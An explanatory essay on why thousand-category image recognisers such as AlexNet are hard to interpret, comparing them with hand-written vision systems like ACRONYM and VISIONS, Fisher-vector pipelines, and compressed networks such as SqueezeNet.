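# Why image recognisers that know a thousand kinds of object are hard to explain, and whether hand-written code would be easier

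## What does an object recogniser do, and what would explain it?

An object recogniser is a program that names the kind of object shown in a photograph, using only the pixels. People use these programs to search and label large collections of pictures. Since the early 2010s, nearly all the accurate ones have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings come from a training procedure rather than a programmer. Anyone with a copy of such a network can read every number in it and rerun every step, but usually still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog.

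### From a photograph to a label

AlexNet is a convenient example. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network, and its contest win that year turned the field towards deep learning. AlexNet is small and old by present standards, but later convolutional networks share its basic design.

Suppose the photograph shows a leopard. The program scales and crops it to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the picture enters the network as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

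The first layer holds 96 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, the numbers that training sets; here it covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which makes 363 weights. The program lays the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the weight that falls on it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₆₃x₃₆₃ + b)

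The network then shifts the filter four pixels along and repeats the sum, until it has covered the whole picture. Each sum is a "neuron". The outputs of one filter form a map, with high values wherever the patch resembled the filter's pattern. The network is called "convolutional" because it reuses the same weights at every position, which assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one corner is worth detecting in another. After training, many of AlexNet's first-layer filters respond to edges of a particular direction and spacing, and others to blobs of colour.

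The second layer takes the first layer's maps as input, and so on through five convolutional layers. Between some of them, a pooling step shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The first layer has more than 250,000 neurons and the fifth has 43,264. Three more layers follow, with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 neurons, and each of their neurons takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. The last 1,000 numbers are scores, one for each category. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The category with the highest probability is the label. For the leopard in the AlexNet paper, the only plausible alternatives among the top five were other cats. Researchers usually report a recogniser's top-1 accuracy, which is how often the correct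 category comes first, and its top-5 accuracy, which is how often the correct category is among the first five.

Nobody chose AlexNet's 60 million weights. They began as small random numbers. The training program ran 128 labelled photographs through the network at a time and computed a loss L, which is large when the correct categories received low probabilities. Calculus then gives a slope for every weight, ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. The program nudged each weight the other way, by this rule:

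v ← 0.9v − 0.0005·ε·w − ε·∂L/∂w, then w ← w + v

Here ε sets the size of the step, the term 0.9v carries over part of the previous step, and the middle term pulls each weight slightly towards zero. Krizhevsky and colleagues made about 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs, which took five to six days on two graphics processors. These passes adjusted the weights roughly 840,000 times, without anyone stating what a leopard looks like.

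Later networks are deeper but are still built from weighted sums and slopes. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained networks of up to 152 layers, in which each group of layers computes a correction to its own input. A combination of several of these networks had a top-5 error of 3.57%.

### The photographs

All these networks learned from ImageNet-1k, the standard collection for the task. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories, with 732 to 1,300 in each, plus 50,000 photographs for validation and 100,000 for testing. The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. The organisers picked categories that don't contain one another, so "dog" and "whippet" could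 not both be on the list.

Some categories, such as manhole covers, ponchos and spiderwebs, are easy to tell apart. Others, such as breeds of dog, differ by details that most people could not name. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, and the list now has 120 breeds.

The organisers collected candidate pictures through search engines, in several languages, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the object named by its label. Harder categories needed more votes. Five people might be needed to settle on a Burmese cat, but far fewer to settle on a cat. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only five wrong labels. But even a correct label can be a matter of convention, because each photograph has one official label even if it shows several things. Krizhevsky and colleagues mention pictures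 of a grille and of cherries where the intended subject is ambiguous. A recogniser that scores well on ImageNet-1k has therefore learned something about photographers and labellers as well as about objects.

### A short recipe and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. They and their colleagues understand the code well enough to teach it, but they write that nobody they know feels they grasp how the trained network works. They attribute this to how little the visual world can be compressed.

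AlexNet's code is tiny compared with its weights. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet*, part of a widely used library for building neural networks, defines a slight variant of AlexNet in under forty lines, most of which name a layer and its size. The weights are 61,100,840 numbers in a 233-megabyte file, and would fill about 122,000 pages if printed at 500 numbers to a page. With these weights, the network reaches 56.5% top-1 and 79.1% top-5 accuracy.

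This comparison is slightly too favourable to the code, because those forty lines can't recognise anything without either the weights or the 1.28 million labelled photographs needed to compute them. People can understand the code, but it contains no information about what a leopard looks like. Lillicrap and Kording concede that someone who heard the whole dataset read aloud would not take it all in.

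### What people ask for when they ask for an explanation

The request to "explain the network" is incomplete. Thompson points out in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that an explanation answers a why-question about a phenomenon, and that an object by itself is not a phenomenon. So whether a network is a black box depends on what one wants to know about it. A neural network is perfectly transparent, for example, to someone who wants to know which function it computes.

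Someone whose picture of a husky was labelled "transverse flute" wants to know why that image got that label. An engineer who has to vouch for the program on photographs nobody has tried yet needs to know how the whole system works. A scientist may ask how the system came to be that way, and the code, the data and the training rule already provide a good answer. Lillicrap and Kording think this is the most useful answer available, and recommend that neuroscientists ask the same question about brains. But it does not answer the other two questions. We can expect the loss to fall because of the training rule, but we cannot tell from the rule which properties of a husky the finished network will use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain this by saying that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". Researchers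 in their field, mechanistic interpretability, try to answer the engineer's question by working out the internal steps through which a network handles inputs it has never met.

Whatever the request, we can check whether the answer is faithful, complete, and short enough for a person to grasp.

A faithful explanation matches what the system does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a weak and a strong version. A weakly faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the network, and a strongly faithful one also predicts intermediate values close to the network's at each layer, over some stated set of inputs. The difference matters in practice. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice, where a program predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a rule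 that mentions only race could reproduce most of the predictions, and anyone who took that rule for an explanation would be wrong about what the program computes.

*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) adopts a definition in which an explanation is complete if it covers the whole model. For the last test, *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) describes a check of "grasp-ability", which is whether the intended audience can use the explanation, even if it is not rigorous.

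Three possible explanations of why a network correctly labelled a photograph of a Siberian husky differ in how faithful they are to the network and how easy they are to understand. The first is a printout of every weight and every operation. It is faithful, and *Explaining Explanations* (2018) grants that such a listing is perfectly complete, but no one can take it in. The second is a saliency map, which shades the pixels that most affected the score. Anyone can read it at a glance, but it leaves out what the network did with those pixels. Rudin prints two such maps for a single picture of a husky, one for the evidence that it is a husky and one for the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. The third is the sentence "it has pointed ears and a masked face". This is very easy to understand, but if the score really depended on the snow around the dog, the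 sentence would be false as an account of the network, even though it is true of huskies.

Rudin goes further and argues that explanations of a black box must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. This seems right for an explanation meant to be both faithful and complete at full precision, but it does not follow for partial explanations, which can leave out a great deal and still be accurate about everything they mention. How much an explanation can leave out depends on its purpose. Someone who has to guarantee the network's behaviour needs more detail than someone who is curious about it.

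The more practical worry is that graspability is the easiest test to pass dishonestly. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* warns that people's preference for simple explanations can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Thompson likewise distinguishes understanding from the feeling of having understood, which a wrong explanation can produce just as easily. *Explaining Explanations* suggests judging a method across its full range of explanations, from the simplest to the most detailed, so that a reader who doubts the simple version can ask for more detail.

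### Inherent and added difficulty

A trained recogniser could be hard to explain because of the task or because of the way people make recognisers. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, drew a similar distinction for software, dividing its difficulties into essence and accidents. The essence is the set of interlocking concepts that a program has to get right, which stays the same however the program is written. Accidents are difficulties that come from how software is produced at a given time, such as awkward languages or slow machines. Brooks argues that high-level programming languages succeeded because they freed programmers from thinking about registers and bits, which had never been part of the problem, but that they could not simplify the problem itself. He also warns that where complexity is essential, a description that abstracts it away often abstracts away the essence too.

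Brooks was writing about the labour of building programs, but his distinction also applies to the labour of understanding them. A difficulty is inherent if any recogniser of the same quality would have it, however people made it, and added if it comes from the method and another method could avoid it. Telling 120 breeds of dog apart is an inherent difficulty of ImageNet-1k. AlexNet also contains an added one. Its filters sit in two groups, one largely insensitive to colour and the other largely colour-specific, and this division reappeared in every training run. Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute it to a memory limit. The network did not fit into the three gigabytes on one graphics processor, so they spread it over two and connected the halves only at certain layers.

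Brooks observed that removing every accident will not give a tenfold improvement unless accidents make up more than nine tenths of all effort. The same limit applies here. If a fraction a of the difficulty is added, a method that removes all of that fraction divides the total by no more than 1/(1 − a), so if half the difficulty is added, the method can at most halve the work.

Any claim about proportions needs a measure of how much there is to explain. The usual candidate is description length, the number of bits needed to write down a program or a piece of data in a given format. A string of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 can be written as a one-line program that prints "0001" 2,500 times, while a record of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

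The example comes from Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, which also defines the ideal version of the measure, Kolmogorov complexity, as the length of the shortest program that prints the data and then halts. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. No general procedure can find the shortest program. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls an object simple if it has at least one short description and complex if all its descriptions are long. Finding one short description therefore proves that an object is simple, but failing to find one does not prove that it is complex. PyTorch's copy of AlexNet takes about two billion bits at 32 bits a weight, so a recogniser of its accuracy needs at most that many and may need far fewer.

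A shorter description is not always clearer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard good explanations as a kind of compression, but they doubt that a zip file gives anyone more understanding than the original file.

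## Why was a recogniser for a thousand kinds of object never written by hand?

For about twenty-five years after 1966, many of the researchers who wanted computers to name objects in photographs tried to write down what the objects look like. Their programs could find aircraft, runways, houses and telephone poles, but each program handled only a small set of things in one kind of scene. The best-documented of these projects suggests that the variety of photographs was a bigger obstacle than the work of typing in a thousand descriptions. Its builders typed their descriptions fairly quickly, but ran into trouble when they widened the range of photographs.

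### The summer of 1966

In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) planned to have MIT's summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". He chose vision partly because people could work on parts of it separately. One set of programs would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". Another would describe the shapes and surfaces of the regions. The final goal was to name the objects by matching them against a vocabulary of known ones.

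Papert promised only part of a system and fixed the structure only for the first phase, up to some point in July, so it is unfair to call this a plan to solve vision in a single summer, as people often do. But the plan does put naming last, as if a program could find the objects in a picture before it had any information about what they were. Papert already doubted part of this order, writing that separating object from background would be impossible without considerable analysis of shape and surface, so those two goals could not really be pursued separately. Later projects had the same problem with naming, because their programs needed some information about what the objects were in order to find them.

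Nobody reached the final goal that summer, but the laboratory kept working on computer vision. Three years later, *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) described that work in detail.

### An airliner made of swept shapes

ACRONYM, a Stanford system of the late 1970s, started from geometry. Brooks et al. (1979), in *The ACRONYM Model-Based Vision System*, describe a program whose user supplies a model of an object in a special modelling language. A set of rules then works out how the object should look from a given viewpoint, and a matching program searches the photograph for that appearance. (This is Rodney Brooks, not the Brooks of *No Silver Bullet*.)

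The models consisted of "generalised cones". To make one, the user chose a flat cross-section, a line or curve for it to move along, and a rule for how it changed as it moved. A circle of constant size moving along a straight line sweeps out a cylinder, which can represent a fuselage. A cross-section that shrinks as it moves produces something like a wing. The user then joined the parts into a hierarchy, with the fuselage and wings at the top and the engine pods and tail attached to them.

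Because the model was three-dimensional, nobody had to describe each view of the aircraft separately. The program predicted which features would still appear when the viewpoint changed, mainly long thin regions called ribbons. It looked for large ribbons first, made a tentative identification, and then checked for smaller ones in the expected places. It found a Lockheed L-1011 airliner this way in an aerial photograph of San Francisco airport, using the horizontal stabilisers and engine pods to confirm the identification.

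This took about sixty rules. Most of them concerned cameras, simple solids and relative positions, so they could be reused for vehicles, the next kind of object planned. The builders expected to need few new rules after the first four or five kinds, and guessed that a complete system would have about 500. They wanted an analyst of aerial photographs with no expertise in programming vision systems to be able to set up a new task in a week.

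A hand-written shape model can recognise an object only if someone can state the object's shape. This is possible for an airliner, because a factory builds every copy to the same drawings. If it were possible for every kind of object, a recogniser for a thousand kinds would have needed little more than a thousand shape models. But many of the categories in ImageNet-1k have no shape that someone can state. A poncho takes the shape of whoever is wearing it, and a whippet has the same parts as the other 119 breeds of dog on the list, in slightly different proportions.

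### A small program for each kind of object

VISIONS, a system from the University of Massachusetts, was meant for scenes in which shape is often a poor guide to what an object is. Its developers first reported on it in 1978 and refined it for eleven years. *The Schema System* (Draper, Collins and colleagues, 1989) describes its mature form. Each kind of object has its own small program, called a schema. The schemas run in parallel and share their findings through a common store called the "blackboard".

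A schema contains a list of possible evidence, one or more procedures for gathering it, and a rule that turns the evidence into one of five grades of confidence, from "no evidence" to "strong belief". The schema for road shoulders is one of the simplest. Shoulders in New England are generally dirt or gravel and have no distinct shape, so the schema relies on colour, texture and position. A general-purpose routine scores how closely a region's colour and texture resemble those of a road shoulder, from −10 to 10. A score above 1 counts in favour, a score below −1 counts against, and anything between is neutral. A region with the right colour and texture, next to a confidently identified road, gets "strong belief". If the colour or texture is wrong, the region gets at most "slim evidence", wherever it lies.

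Painted road markings needed more code because they are so thin that the program often lost them when it divided the picture into regions. One procedure starts from long, high-contrast lines. It discards any in the top third of the picture, which it treats as above the horizon, extends the rest, pairs parallel lines, and checks that the strip between them is smooth and either yellow or white. This fails on sharp bends, so a second procedure starts from a region of the right colour and looks for lines along its edges.

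People who ask for a readable recogniser usually hope for rules like these. A driver could check them, and they describe exactly what the program does, because the program runs them.

The program had 17 schemas for road scenes, including ones for stop signs, telephone wires, tree trunks, sky, and the road scene as a whole. Draper and colleagues show results on four photographs of roads around Amherst, and on three of houses, for which they used an older set of schemas. Each picture was 256 pixels square and took the program one to two hours, not counting the time to divide it into regions and lines. The program labelled most of the objects it had schemas for. In one picture it left a large area blank, because the area was mostly barn and nobody had written a barn schema. It also missed the left-hand road marking in that picture, because it could not gather enough evidence for the correct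 candidate it had constructed. The team proposed fixing this by adding the knowledge that a road with a marking on the right must also have one on the left.

The problem with Papert's order of work appears here too. The region-finding program broke the road into fragments where it entered shadow, because it grouped pixels by colour and brightness and contained no information about roads. Telephone wires were even harder to find. They often differed from the sky by four or five brightness levels out of 255, and searching the whole picture for anything similar would have turned up an enormous number of candidates. The wire schema worked only if the sky and telephone-pole schemas had first narrowed down where to look.

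Even this system was only partly hand-written. People typed in the fact that a shoulder lies beside a road, but the scoring routine took its expected colours and textures, including the colour of gravel, from statistics on training images in which people had labelled the regions by hand.

### The cost of one more kind

Few groups reported how long their descriptions took to write, but the VISIONS team did. *Knowledge-Directed Vision* (Draper, Hanson and Riseman, 1996) puts the team's road knowledge at one and a half person-months for about twenty objects, or less than two working days each. At that rate a thousand kinds would take 75 person-months, a little over six years of one person's time. That is not much work for a research field, and Cyc, the long-running project to type common sense into a computer, has taken far more.

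The work per object did not stay constant, for reasons related to what the twenty objects had in common. If it had, someone would probably have written the thousand-category recogniser in the 1990s. The builders assumed the camera was looking down the road from a driver's position, and gave each object one viewpoint and one scale. They also had a decade's worth of routines for finding lines and regions. When a schema failed because the right routine did not exist, work stopped while someone invented it, which Draper and colleagues say often meant a major research effort.

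Their example of a failing description is a house. In their schemas for house scenes, houses had windows and windows had shutters. When the team found a photograph of a house without shutters, they had to loosen the description to include it, which made it also fit more things that are not houses. Allowing for different viewpoints loosens a description in the same way. A window is a rectangle from straight in front, a trapezoid from one side, and any four-sided shape if the camera can be anywhere, and a photograph contains many other four-sided shapes.

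One way round this is to split a category until its members look alike, but Draper and colleagues observe that houses might have to be split down to individual homes. Another is to look for a single kind of description that suits everything, but objects differ in which properties are worth measuring. Counting colours makes sense for a house, which seldom has more than two, but hardly any for a tree. The VISIONS team therefore let every schema use whatever measurements suited its object, so work on one object did not necessarily help with the next.

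The program also had to resolve conflicts between kinds. When two schemas matched the same part of a picture, it used a rule written for that pair if the builders had foreseen the clash, as they had for tree trunks and telephone poles. Otherwise it chose the schema with the higher confidence and broke ties by colour and texture, which the 1989 paper calls "a weak and inherently errorful method". Seventeen kinds make 136 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Most of those pairs, such as manhole covers and whippets, would never be confused and need no rule. But the 120 dog breeds alone make 7,140 pairs, and in nearly all of them the two breeds share their parts, their texture and much of their range of colours.

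Draper and colleagues conclude that systems of this type had depended on a "small world", with few objects, tight constraints on how each could look, and at least the possibility of describing everything in view. Widening that world made the descriptions both looser and more numerous. They blamed immature vision routines and the lack of a good way to choose which routine to run when, and hoped that better recovery of three-dimensional shape would revive the approach.

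Some of the team's difficulties clearly came from their tools rather than the task itself. About half the vision routines of the time were written in the language C, and the team had to rewrite them in Lisp before the schemas could use them. Faster computers would have shortened the two-hour runs. But neither a shared language nor faster computers would have solved the problem of a house without shutters. Houses vary, and any recogniser has to cope with that. It is less clear whether a short set of principles would be enough to do so. David Marr, a vision theorist at MIT, had already allowed in the 1970s that some problems may have no theory simpler than the full set of interacting processes that solves them.

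### Measurements by hand, decisions by training

In the approach that took over in the 2000s, people still chose what to measure, but they no longer wrote rules for interpreting the measurements, such as "road markings are yellow or white". The program computed the same long list of measurements for every photograph, and a training procedure used labelled examples to set how much each measurement counted towards each category.

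Its most successful version for ImageNet used "Fisher vectors", which Florent Perronnin, Jorge Sánchez and their colleagues at Xerox's European research centre developed for large collections of photographs. Their team won the 2011 ImageNet contest using Fisher vectors, and the 2010 winners had used a closely related method.

The pipeline first covers the photograph with thousands of small overlapping patches of several sizes. For each patch, the program computes a descriptor called SIFT. David Lowe invented SIFT, having earlier written a program that matched rigid three-dimensional models to the lines in a picture. SIFT divides the patch into a grid of 4 by 4 cells and records how strongly the brightness in each cell changes in each of eight directions, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then reduces these to 64 numbers while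 keeping as much of the variation as possible.

The program then builds a kind of visual vocabulary by fitting a set of overlapping clusters, say 1,024, to descriptors from many photographs. Cluster k has a typical descriptor μₖ, a spread σₖ and a share πₖ of all the patches. Nobody names the clusters, but one might happen to collect patches with a dark blob on a light background, which would be useful for recognising leopards.

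A Fisher vector records how the patches of one photograph depart from this vocabulary. Let γₖ(x) be the probability that a patch with descriptor x belongs to cluster k, and let N be the number of patches. For every cluster the program computes two sums over all the patches:

aₖ = (1 / (N√πₖ)) · Σ γₖ(x) · (x − μₖ)/σₖ

bₖ = (1 / (N√(2πₖ))) · Σ γₖ(x) · [(x − μₖ)²/σₖ² − 1]

The sum aₖ shows the direction in which the photograph's patches differ, on average, from the cluster's typical patch. The sum bₖ shows whether they are more or less spread out than usual. Each has 64 components, so one photograph yields 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 numbers. The program repeats the calculation for the top, middle and bottom thirds of the picture, to keep rough information about where things are, and joins the four results. After some rescaling, this gives a list z of 524,288 numbers.

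Only now do the categories come in. Each one has its own list of weights, and its score is a single weighted sum:

score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + v₅₂₄₂₈₈z₅₂₄₂₈₈ + b

Training sets the last layer's weights for "leopard" so that photographs of leopards score higher than photographs of the other 999 categories.

### Half a billion learned numbers

With 1,000 categories, the trained part of this pipeline contains 524,288 × 1,000 weights, or about 524 million. The vocabulary and the squeezing step add only about 140,000 more. AlexNet, with 61 million, is between eight and nine times smaller. The total depends on how finely the designers cut up the vocabulary and the picture:

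| Recogniser | Numbers that reach the final classifier | Learned numbers in all |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors, 256 clusters, whole picture only | 32,768 | about 33 million |
| Fisher vectors, 256 clusters, whole picture and three strips | 131,072 | about 131 million |
| Fisher vectors, 1,024 clusters, whole picture and three strips | 524,288 | about 524 million |
| AlexNet | 4,096 | about 61 million |

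A small Fisher-vector system could therefore be about half the size of AlexNet. The ones that competed for the best accuracy were bigger, and competitors commonly averaged several classifiers, each with its own full set of weights. Recognisers were therefore already too big for anyone to read before deep learning. The complaint that nobody can take in tens of millions of numbers applies at least as strongly to Fisher-vector systems as to the neural networks that replaced them.

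The older pipeline and AlexNet are both large, but not in quite the same way. Each weight in the older pipeline has a meaning that can be stated. For example, a weight might determine how much the score for "leopard" rises when patches in the top third of the picture differ from cluster 417 along the twelfth component of the descriptor. That statement is exact but nearly useless to a person, because the twelfth component is itself a mixture of 128 edge measurements and there are another 524,287 such statements about leopards. Still, the chain from measurement to score is short. In AlexNet, training also sets the measurements, and an early weight affects the score only through several layers of later weights.

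AlexNet's last layer, however, uses 4,096 numbers per photograph, 128 times fewer than the large Fisher vector, and holds only about 4.1 million of the network's weights. Deep learning moved most of the learned numbers from the final decision into the features, which made the features harder to explain and the final decision much smaller.

None of this proves that recognition needs so many numbers. Both methods fit many adjustable weights to examples, and little in either keeps the number of weights small. The large number could therefore still be an added difficulty that comes from training in general, though deep learning cannot have introduced it.

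### The 2012 contest and after

AlexNet won the 2012 contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up, which averaged several classifiers trained on Fisher vectors from different hand-designed features, had 26.2%. This gap slightly overstates the basic network's advantage, because the winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger ImageNet collection. Krizhevsky and colleagues also report that one network had a top-5 error of 17.0% on the 2010 contest's photographs, against 25.7% for the best published result with Fisher vectors. Its top-1 error was 37.5%, against 45.7%.

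By 2012 the readable method had been uncompetitive for years, and the networks beat a rival that was already unreadable and often larger. The field therefore did not give up readability to gain accuracy, but it did give up human control over the measurements. For example, a person had decided that SIFT should have eight edge directions and sixteen cells, and could give reasons for it.

Accuracy has since risen far above that of either. In 2022 researchers at Google reported 91.0% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1k for a network called CoCa. It has 2.1 billion weights, about four times as many as the large Fisher-vector classifier, and its error rate is roughly a fifth as high.

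### If a language model does the typing

The VISIONS team wrote a schema, ran it on a representative set of images, noted the failures, revised the code and ran it again. The labour involved was one of the main things that kept them from experimenting more widely. A language model that writes software can now repeat these steps in minutes, and can keep doing so for a thousand categories.

The best-known programs of this general type still use a trained recogniser, however. In ViperGPT, which Dídac Surís, Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick presented in 2023, a language model answers a question about a picture by writing a short Python program. For a question about sharing muffins fairly among children, the program finds the muffins and the children, counts both and divides. The logic is easy to follow, but the line that finds the muffins calls a neural network, so the part of the task that VISIONS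 did poorly still depends on trained weights.

A program comparable to the schemas would have to get from pixels to a label without trained weights, including weights copied into the source code as tables of constants. Guessing gives 0.1% top-1 accuracy on a thousand categories, and Fisher vectors reached about 54% on the 2010 photographs. If such a program came close to 54%, it would show that the VISIONS team had mainly lacked people. If it stayed far below that after unlimited revision, the more likely cause would be the problem the team met with the house without shutters, where every correction that makes the program accept a missed object also makes it accept some false ones.

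## How small can a recogniser for a thousand categories be?

A recogniser as accurate as AlexNet on ImageNet-1k can fit in a file of less than half a megabyte, about 1/500 the size of AlexNet's own weights. So "60 million weights" is far too high an estimate of how much needs explaining, at least for that level of accuracy.

Every published size is only an upper bound, and someone may produce a smaller working file next year.

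### Why the number of weights is misleading

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy example in which a program has to choose 1,000 numbers so that the first hundred add up to 1, the second hundred add up to 2, and so on, until the last hundred add up to 10. The program stores 1,000 numbers, but they have to satisfy only ten constraints. Trained networks also have many more numbers than constraints, although nobody can list their constraints so neatly.

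Some of the information in a network's file is unnecessary. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep all their connections, the network's output stays the same. The file still records the order of the neurons in each layer. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, such as AlexNet has, this takes about 43,000 bits, a tiny share of AlexNet's two billion. Storing the weights with more precision than they need wastes much more. Each weight normally takes 32 bits, enough for about seven decimal digits, but a trained network usually gives nearly the same labels after small random changes to its weights. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, conclude that a list of a network's weights carries some irrelevant information, and they subtract an allowance for it when they measure size.

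Being able to delete many of a network's weights does not prove that it has learned anything general. Zhou and colleagues also trained networks on small photographs with randomly assigned labels, which a network can only memorise. They could still delete half the weights with almost no loss of accuracy on the training set. When they deleted more, accuracy fell faster in the networks that had more random labels to memorise.

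### Deleting and rounding weights

The best-known recipe for shrinking a finished network comes from Han, Mao and Dally (2015), in *Deep Compression*. It has three steps.

The first is pruning. The program trains the network as usual, deletes every connection whose weight is close to zero, and retrains the rest to make up for the deletions. This cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million.

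The second is rounding, or quantisation. The program groups each layer's weights into clusters and replaces each weight with its cluster's shared value. The file then stores only a short table of shared values and, for each weight, which value to use. With n weights, k shared values and b bits for each value, the total is n·log₂k + k·b bits. Sixteen weights at 32 bits each take 512 bits, but with four shared values they take 16 × 2 + 4 × 32 = 160 bits. Han and colleagues allowed 256 values in each of AlexNet's convolutional layers and 32 in each of the later layers, then trained the shared values a little further.

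The last step, Huffman coding, gives shorter codes to the most common values. In the end, each remaining weight took about four bits for its value and three for its position.

Compression shrank AlexNet from 240 MB to 6.9 MB without changing its top-1 accuracy of 57.2%. VGG-16, a larger network from 2014, went from 552 MB to 11.3 MB and became slightly more accurate, at 68.8%. Pruning or rounding alone began to lower accuracy once the file fell below about 8% of its original size, but using both together reduced the file to 3% without lowering accuracy.

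Han and colleagues shrank AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which has 38 million weights, to 2.4% of its original size, but shrank the first convolutional layer only to about 21%. That convolutional layer contains the edge and colour filters, which are the easiest part of the network for a person to interpret. So most of what they removed came from layers that nobody could interpret.

### Networks that start small

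A designer can also avoid the waste from the start. *SqueezeNet* (Iandola, Han and colleagues, 2016) does this mainly by using filters with fewer weights. A filter that covers 3 by 3 positions needs nine times as many weights as one that covers a single position, and the number of weights also grows with the number of input maps. SqueezeNet therefore uses many single-position filters, and it merges its maps into a smaller number before applying any larger filter. Its first such module turns 96 maps into 128 using 11,920 weights, whereas an ordinary layer of 3-by-3 filters would need about 110,000.

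SqueezeNet has 1,248,424 weights, which take up 4.8 MB at full precision, and reaches 57.5% top-1 and 80.3% top-5 accuracy. Iandola and colleagues applied Deep Compression to this already small network, which shrank the file tenfold, to 0.47 MB, and left 421,098 weights, with no loss of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues later pruned and rounded the weights of a version of MobileNet, a network designed for phones, to reduce it to 452 KB. Its accuracy after pruning was 60%.

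Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. For each photograph, the large network produces a thousand probabilities, and the small network is trained to match all of them. Ordinary training uses only the correct label. If the large network gives a husky some chance of being a malamute and none of being a manhole cover, the small one learns from that too. Microsoft researchers used distillation in 2022 to train TinyViT, which reached 84.8% accuracy with 21 million weights, about as good as a network four times its size. TinyViT also learned from a larger ImageNet collection, so its small size is not due to distillation alone. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording considered work of this kind and judged that networks trained on ImageNet could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 free parameters. They added that people cannot meaningfully understand the compressed versions.

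Much of the recent work aims at microcontrollers, the cheap chips inside appliances and sensors. These chips keep a network's weights in storage and its intermediate results in a separate working memory. *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026) puts the accuracy of a network called MCUNet at 70.7% and gives 512 KB as the limit on working memory. The chip in question has 2 MB of storage. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists MCUNet at 68.7% with a "model size" of 0.51 MB. That figure seems to be the limit on working memory rather than the size of the weights, so it doesn't show that MCUNet is a large improvement on SqueezeNet.

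*STResNet & STYOLO* (2026) describes STResNetMicro, a network with 1.5 million weights and 66.7% accuracy. The small version of MobileNetV3, from 2019, reaches 67.4% with 2.53 million weights. STResNetMicro is about nine percentage points more accurate than SqueezeNet, which is a decade older, and has only a fifth more weights. If Deep Compression shrank STResNetMicro tenfold too, the file would take about 0.6 MB.

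### Half a megabyte as text

Half a megabyte holds 500,000 characters of plain text, which is 12,500 lines of 40 characters, or a book of about 250 pages. One patient person could read that much code. AlexNet's weights would fill 122,000 pages, too many for anyone to read.

This does not mean that a readable program of 12,500 lines exists. The half-megabyte file is compressed, and ordinary source code often shrinks to about a quarter of its length when zipped, so the same amount of information might fill 50,000 lines of normal code. At least 99.8% of the length of AlexNet's file was unnecessary, because the smaller recogniser is just as accurate. More importantly, though, the smaller file still consists of rounded weights, and a reader who could not follow AlexNet's 61 million weights would not find 421,098 much easier.

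If the categories shared nothing, each would get 500 bytes, or about a dozen short lines, which might be enough to describe a leopard briefly. In SqueezeNet, however, the categories share most of the weights. The last layer holds about 102 surviving weights and one constant for each category, which take under 80 bytes at six bits each, plus a record of which of 512 features the weights apply to. The other 318,000 weights compute those features, which have no names and are used by all thousand categories.

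All these sizes also leave out the program that runs the network. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) counts the source code, the libraries and all the supporting software as part of a full description. The standard libraries are far larger than half a megabyte. But a recogniser needs little more than multiplication, addition and comparison, so a plain program for one network would probably add only a few thousand characters.

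### How many numbers does training need to adjust?

Li and colleagues approached the question from another direction. Instead of shrinking a finished network, they limited how many numbers training could adjust. They wrote the full list of D weights as

θ = θ₀ + P·z

where θ₀ is the random starting point, z is a short list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random table that spreads each of those d numbers over all D weights. Training adjusts only z. A short seed is enough to regenerate θ₀ and P, so a file needs only the seed and z. Li and colleagues raised d until the network reached 90% of the accuracy of a normally trained one, and called that value of d the intrinsic dimension.

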